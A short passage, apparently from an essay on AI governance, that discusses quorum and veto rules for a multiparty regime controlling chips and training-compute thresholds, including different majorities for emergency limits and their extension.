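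A larger quorum makes rules harder to impose but easier to block. If nine parties share control and six must sign, five can't impose a rule, but any four can block one. If Washington and Beijing each have a veto, neither can use the controls on chips against the other, but either can prevent the threshold from being lowered as training becomes more efficient. The parties could require different majorities for different decisions. For example, five of the nine could impose an emergency limit for 30 days, and seven could be required to extend it.
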